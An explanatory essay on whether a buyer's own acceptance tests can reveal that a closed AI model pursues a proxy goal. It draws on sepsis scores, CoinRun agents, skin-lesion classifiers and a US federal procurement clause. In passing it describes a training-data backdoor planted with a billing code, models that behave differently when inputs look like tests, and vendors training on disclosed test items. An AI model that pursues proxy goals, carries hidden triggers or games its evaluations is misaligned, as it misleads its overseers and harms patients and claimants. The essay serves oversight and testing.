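# Can a buyer's own acceptance tests show that a purchased AI model pursues the wrong goal?

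## What the buyer of a closed model can see and test

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning model keeps its skill in new conditions but works towards something other than the intended goal, typically something that coincided with that goal during training. A buyer that cannot inspect a model's workings has one main safeguard of its own, which is to run test cases through the model before accepting it. Whether this acceptance test can reveal a wrong goal depends on what the buyer can see and how it chooses and scores the cases.

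Suppose a hospital buys a model that gives every inpatient an urgency score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes, so that staff can go first to the patients who most need them. The vendor trained the model on several years of records from other hospitals. In those records, by the time patients were very sick, a doctor had usually ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a nurse had started antibiotics. The model may have learned to detect these signs of staff concern instead of the illness. If so, it will rank most of the ward correctly but give low scores to the patients the hospital bought it to find, those who are getting worse without staff noticing.

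The example is based on a real case. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the first version of a model that Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, sells to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment.

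Not all of that fall is due to a proxy (a feature the model follows in place of the intended goal). Less information is available early in a stay, and the performance of a simple comparison model that used no staff orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic has since released a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured its performance at 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, and at 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff had recognised the illness. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

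### What the vendor holds and what the buyer holds

A model of this kind is a mathematical function that turns a patient's record into a score, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The vendor collects training data, here the old records, and labels each one with the right answer. Suppose the labels in the example come from a panel of doctors who read each chart afterwards and judged how urgently the patient had needed treatment. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the scores come close to the labels. The measure of closeness is the training signal, which engineers usually call the objective function. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as the only guidance the learning algorithm has about what good outputs look like.

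The labels in the example are sound, since the panel judged illness and not worry. But if following the illness and following the orders both match the labels closely on the training records, the signal barely favours one over the other. (A model's "goal" here is only shorthand for what its outputs track from case to case. The model need not want anything.)

Staff behaviour can carry a lot of information about patients. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on billing records from 42.9 million hospital stays. The records listed what staff had ordered but included no test results or vital signs. Using the first day's charges, demographic details and information available at admission, a model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full medical record.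 Staff who order a white blood cell count in the middle of the night are already worried about the patient, and the paper cites a finding that patients with a normal count from an unusual hour have had worse three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count.

The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights and the training data. The hospital can send in real or made-up records, read the scores that come back, and consult the vendor's documents. For medical imaging, the US regulator requires instructions for use that describe how to run the model and how it performed in the tests before clearance (American College of Radiology, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, want buyers to consider more than that before installation, including the make-up of the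 training data and the target variable, which is whatever the labels recorded. The target variable matters a good deal because, if the labels had recorded "moved to intensive care", the training signal itself would have favoured predicting staff decisions, which is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. Whether the hospital can see or test anything more depends on the contract.

The hospital also has its own records, which may be its best asset. They show what happened to each patient later and include a time stamp for every order.

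Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) name these degrees of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights, the internal activity as the model processes a case, and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers documents, source code and training data, and a tester can have more or less of it. The hospital has black-box access and a few documents. Besides running a fixed list of cases, its testers can write awkward inputs by hand, or have a search program alter a record step by step and keep the changes that move the score most. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, but many buyers have to make their decision with this level of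 access.

### An acceptance test, step by step

*Acceptance Testing*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, defines the test from the customer's point of view as comparing a product with its specified requirements to determine whether it is ready for delivery or use. The American College of Radiology asks imaging practices to run such tests locally, with their own experts and data and with measures of acceptable performance that they have agreed on beforehand.

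The hospital first writes down a requirement: patients who will need urgent treatment within twelve hours must score higher than patients who will not, whether or not staff have noticed them. Without the last clause, the requirement would allow a model that merely repeats the staff's judgments. The hospital then collects cases, say 2,000 past admissions, and determines the right answer for each. It chooses a scoring rule that reduces the outputs to one number, here the AUROC, and sets a pass mark of 0.80 before anyone has seen a result. Then it runs the model on the cases and decides whether to accept it, reject it or accept it for limited use. Mahmood and colleagues add a trial on live patients, generally before clinicians start acting on the outputs.

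The scoring rule alone can decide whether a model passes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Taking each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis gave a result of 0.86, while treating every score as a separate prediction gave 0.62. A hospital with a pass mark of 0.80 would accept the model under the first rule and reject it under the second, based on the same outputs.

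A representative test set contains cases in the proportions that the buyer expects in use. A series of consecutive recent admissions comes close to this. A synthetic test set contains cases produced by a generator, a simulator or a language model. For example, the hospital might have a program copy real records and remove the orders for antibiotics. Representative sets are the usual choice, but the Department of Defense warns that representativeness is not enough, and may even be counterproductive, when a system has to work on very rare events.

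The most important cases for detecting a wrong goal are conflict cases, where the intended goal and a suspected proxy require different outputs. One example is a patient who is deteriorating but for whom nobody has ordered anything. A model that tracks illness would give this patient a high score, while one that tracks doctors' worry through their orders would give a low score. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a doctor orders a test for a suspected dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still reports high risk because of the order. The two models can produce the same ranking on sick patients with orders and well patients without them, so the scores on those patients could not distinguish the models, however many patients were tested.

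### The acceptance argument

A hospital that accepts a model because it passed is drawing an inference, usually without writing it down. Spelled out, the acceptance argument runs:

1. The test contains conflict cases.
2. There are enough of them.
3. The scoring measures the intended goal.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.

Therefore a pass is evidence against a harmful wrong goal.

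A pass is evidence against a wrong goal to the extent that a model with that goal would be less likely to pass than a model with the right one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model follows staff worry, and that a model with the right goal would pass 95% of the time. If the test has hardly any conflict cases, a worry-following model might pass 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers the hospital's suspicion from 20% to about 19%. If the conflict cases are good enough that a worry-following model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the suspicion to just over 1%, although the certificate would look the same as the one from the weaker test.

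A test can include conflict cases and still have too few of them. If 10 of the 2,000 admissions are conflict cases, a model that gets all ten wrong and everything else right still scores 99.5%. The hospital has to score those cases separately, and with only ten of them, the result depends heavily on chance.

A buyer can easily break the premise about scoring by accident, because the answer key can contain the proxy. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that recognises an infection only where staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out patients with sepsis who never received treatment. If the hospital takes its answers from its own records in the same way, a patient whose sepsis everyone missed is recorded as not having had it, and a model's correct high score for that patient is counted as a false alarm. The choice of definition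 also affects how dependent on staff a model appears to be. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding scores produced after staff ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others.

The last premise, carry-over, concerns what happens after the purchase. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that a clinician who sees an unexpectedly high score may depart from normal practice to find out why, and the model then receives records unlike those it learned from. A capable language model or agent may also respond differently when the input looks like a test.

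The Department of Defense warns that a model can do well on tests by coincidence, because test cases are few compared with possible inputs. It says stakeholders need assurance that the model decides "for the right reasons". Its main remedy is diagnostic tools. Some of these need only inputs and outputs, but others need retraining or a view of the model's internal behaviour, which the buyer of a closed model does not have. Most of that buyer's assurance therefore has to come from the design of the test.

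### Three claims a buyer might want to make

The easiest claim for the hospital to support is that it has found a wrong goal, and the test cases for this need not be representative. Suppose its testers take fifty records of deteriorating patients and remove the orders but leave every sign of illness in place, and the scores fall sharply. If the model otherwise ranks patients well, the testers have good reason to think that it relies on the orders. One strange score would not be enough, since models also make ordinary mistakes.

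The hospital may instead want to say that it has ruled out a particular proxy, such as staff orders. For that, it needs all four premises to hold for that proxy. "Ruled out" can only mean that following the orders is very unlikely to explain the model's behaviour, and how unlikely depends on the number and quality of the conflict cases. The result does not extend to other proxies. A model that ignores orders might still rely on how often nurses record a patient's pulse, or which ward the bed is in.

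Before testers could tell a hospital board that they had ruled out every wrong goal, they would need conflict cases for every possible proxy, including those nobody has thought of. They cannot check the training data to see what correlated with the intended goal. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of software that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception, in which a tester can try every input because the program has a finite set of them. But a record of just forty yes-or-no entries allows about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take some 35 years to test at a thousand a second, and real records also contain measurements and free text. The hospital would also need to know the right score for each combination.

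## Goal misgeneralization and the failures it resembles

The idea of goal misgeneralization comes from research on programs that learn to play simple video games through reinforcement learning. The program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens next. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward guides training, as the doctors' labels did for the hospital's urgency score.

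Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By their definition, it occurs when an agent trained on a reward R is still competent in new surroundings but earns little of R there, because it seems to be pursuing some other reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. An agent that fails without succeeding at something else does not qualify.

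### The coin and the keys

Their first experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin as well and carried on to the end of the level. Nobody had ever rewarded it for that. During training, though, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that make the same behaviour optimal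 throughout training.)

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. For comparison, they worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could be hit only by accident. Even the agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins over 1,000 games. When they let the training coins appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

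A vendor could therefore remove a wrong goal by including a fairly small share of well-chosen training cases, or leave it in place by omitting them. The buyer of a closed model cannot find out which happened.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, Keys and Chests, the proxy was a step toward the goal. The agent moved through a maze, picked up keys and used up one key for each chest it opened. Only opened chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well if it gathered every key it could find and opened chests along the way. The test mazes differed only in the ratio, with twice as many keys as chests. The agent then went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that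 showed what it was carrying. One possible reason it pursued keys is that they turn up more often than rewards, which makes them easier to learn from.

### A definition for any model

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including risk scores and language models. In their terms, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording its instructions or training it on a small amount of extra data. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

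The condition about capabilities goes beyond Langosco and colleagues' definition, and many buyers could not check it. The hospital would need the vendor's help to train the model behind the urgency score a little further and see whether it could then rank the unnoticed patients correctly. The buyer of a language model can at least reword the instructions and see whether the model then does the task.

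Shah and colleagues found one example of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten sample conversations in which the model asked the user for the two unknown numbers in a sum, then gave the answer. Gopher coped with new sums that had one or three unknowns. With no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was before answering. Every sample conversation had contained questions, so "ask at least once, then answer" fitted the samples as well as the intended goal did.

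### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A model may simply stop working in new conditions. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a plain loss of skill. When they left the view alone and swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around the obstacles and followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next. It lost points throughout and scored far below an agent that moved at random.

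The two failures call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions would probably make the agent less clumsy in new conditions. But if the scoring model is biased, better predictions could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong result. A buyer should therefore not assume that a more capable version of a product no longer has the old version's wrong goal.

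Researchers do not always distinguish goal misgeneralization from lost skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid with the goal always in the top right corner and a patch of lava always in the same place. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like lost skill.

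Langosco and colleagues separate the two with a calculation taken from earlier work by Orseau and others on "agents and devices". They record the path that a program takes and compare two explanations of it. On the first, the program is an agent that heads for some destination and makes occasional random mistakes. On the second, it is a device that follows a fixed table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left", and has no destination. Since nobody knows which destination or which table to consider, they average over all of them:

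$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here τ is the path, R is a possible goal, d is a possible table, and each η is the weight given to that goal or table beforehand. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation makes the paths more probable, on average, than the device explanation does.

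They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the calculated probability that an agent had produced them was 0.9999, the same as for paths to the real goal, because the old position is also a possible destination and accounts for every step. They also simulated a program that had memorised one route and wandered at random whenever it was off that route. The probability of an agent was then about 0.07, because no destination explains such wandering well.

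Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule instead of recording them from trained agents, so the calculation has worked only on very clean cases. They acknowledge that it soon becomes unmanageable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible set of possible goals. But it needs only observed behaviour, and a buyer can use the idea without the formula. The hospital's testers can write down in advance the score a worry-following model would give each conflict case. If the mistakes all match these predictions (high scores for healthy patients with many orders, low scores for sick patients with none), a wrong goal is the better explanation, whereas scattered mistakes would suggest lost skill.

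### Overfitting and planted behaviour

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that do not hold even for other cases of the same kind. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained in too narrow a range of environments tend to memorise sequences of moves. Such an agent might finish the levels it practised on but fall into the first pit of a new one. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had learned to handle a wide variety of levels and went wrong when the coin was moved. Buyers can catch overfitting fairly easily, because any fresh set of representative cases will expose it, but the same set may contain no case that exposes a wrong goal.

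Somebody may also plant a behaviour on purpose. Suppose a contractor who prepares the vendor's training data adds several hundred records with a certain billing code, all labelled "not urgent". The model then gives a low score to any patient whose record contains that code. Part of the training signal rewarded this behaviour, so the model has generalized as the contractor wished. For testers, the main difference is that a planted trigger can be harder to guess than a proxy. A proxy must have correlated with the intended goal in training, so people who know the ward have a fair chance of thinking of it. The contractor can choose a code that is unrelated to illness and that no tester would have a reason to try.

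### A wrong training signal

Goal misspecification, in which the training signal itself rewards the wrong thing, is harder to tell apart from misgeneralization. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent maximized its points by going round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Similarly, developers trained a health screening system to predict the cost of patients' care when the aim was to find the sickest patients.

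Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training signal. It scores highly under misspecification, as the circling boat did, and badly under misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, where the reward still counted only the coin. Applying this criterion requires knowing what the training signal was.

The hospital does not know how the training labels were produced. Suppose its tests show that the model gives low scores to deteriorating patients for whom nobody has ordered anything. If a panel of doctors produced the labels, as in the original example, those scores are also wrong by the standard used for labeling, and the model has misgeneralized. But if the labels recorded whether staff moved the patient to intensive care, many of the same scores are right by that standard, because staff do not move patients they are not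 worried about. In that case, the training signal was misspecified. Two vendors could produce models with identical scores in these two ways, and the hospital could not tell them apart with any set of test inputs.

Even specialists with a published account of a model's training can be unsure whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps the training included so few harmful requests that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings on such requests had been inconsistent. Shah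 and colleagues left the case undecided.

A buyer can decide whether to accept a model without knowing the cause of its failure. The hospital's requirement concerned patients, so a model that misses the unnoticed ones fails it however the vendor chose the labels. The cause matters more for the repair. If the model has misgeneralized, the vendor may be able to fix it by adding varied cases with the same kind of label, as randomising 2% of the levels did in CoinRun. If the labels record staff decisions, more of them will reinforce the same error, and the vendor needs new labels.

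The cause also affects how far a buyer can trust the vendor's own test results. A vendor that uses transfers to intensive care as the labels for both training and testing could include thousands of conflict cases and still report an excellent score, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. If a panel of doctors labeled the same cases, the test would reveal the model's fault. A buyer therefore has reason to ask the vendor what the labels recorded, even though it can reject the model without knowing.

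### Does a classifier that reacts to rulers have a goal?

All this is easiest to apply to agents that move toward places, but many purchased models only give a score or a category. Shah and colleagues discuss a program that classified photographs of skin lesions. Its developers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest that this can be described as goal misgeneralization, where the intended goal was to detect tumours but the program learned to detect rulers.

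According to *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology*, doctors often mark a lesion with a surgical pen when they take a biopsy, and they usually biopsy lesions that look suspicious. This is probably why the marks are associated with cancer in old photographs. They reflect a doctor's concern, as do the antibiotic orders in the sepsis records.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial classifier on photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without digitally added scale bars. Without bars, the classifier recognised 94 of the moles as harmless and found 20 of the melanomas. With four of the six types of bar, it recognised at most 47 of the moles as harmless, and with one type it recognised none.

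This classifier appears to respond to the lesion and to certain marks, so any goal one ascribes to it has to include both. "Detect rulers" is too simple a description, because a model that only detected rulers would call every lesion without one harmless, and this one found most of the melanomas in images without a bar. Two types of bar also caused no significant loss in performance.

An earlier experiment with surgical ink fits a mixed goal better. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a classifier approved in Europe on photographs of the same lesions before and after the skin was marked. The classifier recognised 90 of 107 moles as harmless before marking, but only 49 afterwards. Its AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so it could still rank the lesions well, but the ink had pushed the scores up. One possible interpretation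 is that the classifier was detecting lesions that would worry a dermatologist, with the ink as one more sign of worry. The researchers could not establish the cause, but suggested that marked melanomas may have been common among the training images.

With the worst of the scale bars, however, Winkler and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.520, hardly better than guessing. The classifier had lost the skill itself, so it makes little sense to ask what goal it was competently pursuing. A mark in the picture can thus produce something close to a wrong goal in one case and a breakdown in another. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two are difficult to separate in models of this kind, which learn from labelled examples and do not act in an environment.

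### Is behaviour enough?

Hadshar doubts that the known examples prove much. Observers can see what a system does but not what goal it has learned, if it has learned one at all, so the experiments show only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In 2023 she could find such examples only in demonstrations, and in some of these the difference between training and testing was very crude. In one maze, for example, the cheese was always in the top right corner until the researchers moved it. She also regards the ruler case as partly a loss of skill, because a program that relies on rulers will be bad at predicting cancer in more varied pictures. She reasons that organisations are unlikely to deploy models with wrong goals if those models usually perform poorly.

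The charge of crudeness is partly fair. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they say that such examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice. The CoinRun failure also largely disappears when 2% of the training levels change, so it may be uncommon in messy real data. But the maze experiment went further than Hadshar's summary suggests. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, which made the corner an imperfect guide, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since examined over 100 training set-ups.

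Her expectation that poor performance will keep such models out of use is less convincing, because a model that mixes the right goal with a proxy can perform well enough to reach the market. The classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested was on sale and did well on unmarked lesions, so a buyer who tested it only on those would have had no reason to refuse it.

Whether a model contains a goal depends partly on how "goal" is defined. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reserves "internally-represented goals" for systems that consistently choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcome, and it leaves open how far existing models do this. *AI Deception* (2025) also treats goal misgeneralization as something a model has internalised, and compares it to a student who values top marks for their own sake and cheats in the final exam to get them.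 Shah and colleagues deliberately use a weaker definition, under which it is enough that a model's behaviour fits the goal, even if the model has no inner representation of that goal or desire to pursue it.

Hadshar herself mentions the reply that matters most to a buyer, which is that if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, then for practical purposes it does, whatever its internal workings. The hospital will use the scores, and an unnoticed patient with a low score is equally badly off whether the model had the goal of finding worried doctors or followed a crude rule of thumb.

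This reply is good enough for rejecting a model, but behaviour identifies a wrong goal only as far as the tests distinguish it from other goals. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the rules "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" lead to the same behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A buyer can reject the agent without knowing which rule it follows, but needs to know this to accept it for limited use, because it has to predict where the agent will go wrong.

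## What buyers may test and what they test in practice

A tester who wants to tell two possible goals apart, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall, must be free to build unusual cases and run as many as necessary. A buyer's contract determines whether it has that freedom. In the United States, federal agencies that buy language models have one of the broadest rights to test, under a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued the clause as GSAR 552.239-7001 after two rounds of public comment.

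The clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause would not cover the urgency score in the hospital example, even at a federal hospital, unless the score came from a language model. Buyers of ordinary predictive models, and all private buyers, have to negotiate similar rights.

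GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an agency policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. New contracts must include the clause where it applies. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires "appropriate consideration" for such a change, meaning that the government gives the contractor something in return.

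### What the federal clause allows

Suppose a benefits office buys a language model to read claimants' letters and put those from people in serious hardship first. In the vendor's training letters, people in hardship usually said so plainly, often with help from a lawyer or social worker. The model may have learned to rank letters by the word "urgent" and a professional tone. Two useful conflict cases would be a rambling letter that mentions in its fourth paragraph that the landlord is changing the locks on Friday, and a lawyer's letter, marked urgent, about a new telephone number.

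The clause lets the office run such letters through the model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it decides to examine. A model that mistakes tone for need does not quite fit any of the named subjects, but the last category is wide enough to include it. The office may never use this right, or may run only general benchmarks of truthfulness that contain no letters from claimants.

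The buyer can test the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for the government's users. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests. Access to the deployed system matters because the contractor may have added written instructions, reference documents and a program that sends different requests to different models. If the instructions include "give priority to letters marked urgent", the service will prioritize the lawyer's letter even if the underlying model has learned the right goal. The office would miss that fault if it tested only the bare model through a separate connection.

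Agencies also get some information beyond inputs and outputs. For systems that act in several steps, the contractor has to summarize the system's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and its choices between models, to the extent that the system performs and records these things. If the letter-sorting system looked up whether each claimant had a lawyer before ranking the letters, the summary might show the lookup and give the testers a proxy to investigate, but it would not show how much the answer influenced the ranking. As Zava points out, the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

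If the results are bad, the government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems. The office therefore does not have to prove that the model has a wrong goal, or find out whether the training signal was at fault, before it stops relying on the rankings. According to Wiley's alert, the clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so a contractor presumably could not use its standard terms to forbid the tests.

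However, a contract clause binds the contractor only once the contract is signed. An office that wants to test before committing has to arrange a trial or make testing part of the bidding. Zava recommends trying the government-style testing route during a pilot, which would also show whether the promised interface exists.

### Should the vendor know the test?

A contractor that knows the test letters in advance can train the model on them, or adjust the model's instructions until it passes. GSA's June draft gave the government some protection against this. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government could run unannounced assessments with its own benchmarks, and had to disclose those benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor.

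The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a software trade group, objected to undisclosed evaluation methods, and BSA, another, asked GSA to use widely available ones. It is unclear from published descriptions of the final clause whether the government can still keep its benchmarks secret. Will and Zava both describe the government's right to run its own assessments, but neither mentions a right to secrecy. An agency that plans to rely on secrecy should settle this before it sends the contractor any test cases.

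The companies have a reasonable argument, because a secret test can also hide a bad answer key. Suppose the benefits office bases its key on the order in which staff dealt with old letters. If the staff also gave priority to professional letters, the key contains the proxy, and a model that correctly moves the rambling letter up loses a mark. A contractor that could see the key might notice this and object.

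Widely available benchmarks would not solve the office's problem, though. They are unlikely to include letters in which tone and hardship point in opposite directions, and vendors may already have used them in development. The office could instead publish its requirement, scoring rules and a few sample letters, and withhold the other letters. The contractor could then challenge the scoring but could not prepare for every letter.

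A model may also pass disclosed tests because the contractor has repaired it. In CoinRun, adding a small share of varied levels to the training greatly reduced the wrong behaviour, so training on a varied set of disclosed conflict letters may have a similar effect. But the model may learn only those letters. The office can check by testing it on new letters that set tone against hardship in ways the disclosed ones did not, but only if it has kept some back or can write more.

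Secrecy also makes little difference if nobody can say what a right answer is. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that people could understand it very differently. A benchmark for it would partly measure the views of whoever wrote the answer key. "Serious hardship" is easier to define, but the office still has to decide, before it sees any scores, whether a threatened eviction outranks an unpaid heating bill.

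This item is in the clause more because of politics than because of concern about proxies. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the final clause after criticism, but contractors must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods connected with the principles. Those documents could help the office understand what the vendor tested for bias, but they need not cover letters, lawyers or tone.

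### Replacement models and notices of change

Vendors often replace language models, and the office's test results apply only to the model it tested. Under the clause, a contractor that plans to discontinue or replace a model must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions at the same time. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These periods were already in the June draft, which the law firm PilieroMazza described as far less burdensome for contractors than the previous draft. Zava cautions that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

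Having both models available allows a direct comparison on the same letters. Zava suggests comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. These are sensible measures of whether a replacement can do the work, but a total can conceal a change in what the model responds to. Here is an invented result for 1,000 letters, of which 40 are conflict cases:

| | Errors on 960 ordinary letters | Errors on 40 conflict letters | Letters handled correctly |
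|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 50 | 10 | 94% |
| New model | 24 | 36 | 94% |

Judging by the total number of errors, the office has no reason to prefer either model. The new model makes about half as many errors as the old one on ordinary letters, but it gets nine out of ten conflict letters wrong, compared with one in four for the old model. Those conflict letters come from the people the office is most likely to overlook. The office can see this difference only if it labelled the conflict letters beforehand and counts them separately.

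The duty to report changes might not help in such a case. A contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. Zava explains that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, and that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and the negative effects found. If the contractor tests only on ordinary letters, the contractor will see fewer errors after the update and may have nothing to report. A notice can prompt a new test, but the absence of a notice is little evidence about whether the model pursues a proxy.

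Many contractors do not control the model they sell. When an outside provider retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If the contractor passed on the news promptly, an agency would have enough time to run a test it already had. An agency that still had to write the letters and get caseworkers to agree on the right answers might well use up most of that time before it could start testing.

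### What other guidance asks for

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memo on buying AI that encourages federal agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one and to monitor performance during the contract. The memo therefore covers the stage before purchase, where the GSA clause is weakest. For the benefits office, testing the bidders' products on its own past letters would be much better than reading their brochures. The tests would measure accuracy on the office's work, but they would expose a reliance on tone only if enough of the letters had a tone that didn't match the hardship they described.

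IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for public bodies that buy AI, mainly covers the buying process, including defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. Defining the problem could help a buyer find proxies, since an office that has written down "people in serious hardship, however they express themselves" has already partly described its conflict cases. But a general standard cannot supply the list of suspected proxies, which has to come from somebody who knows how claimants write.

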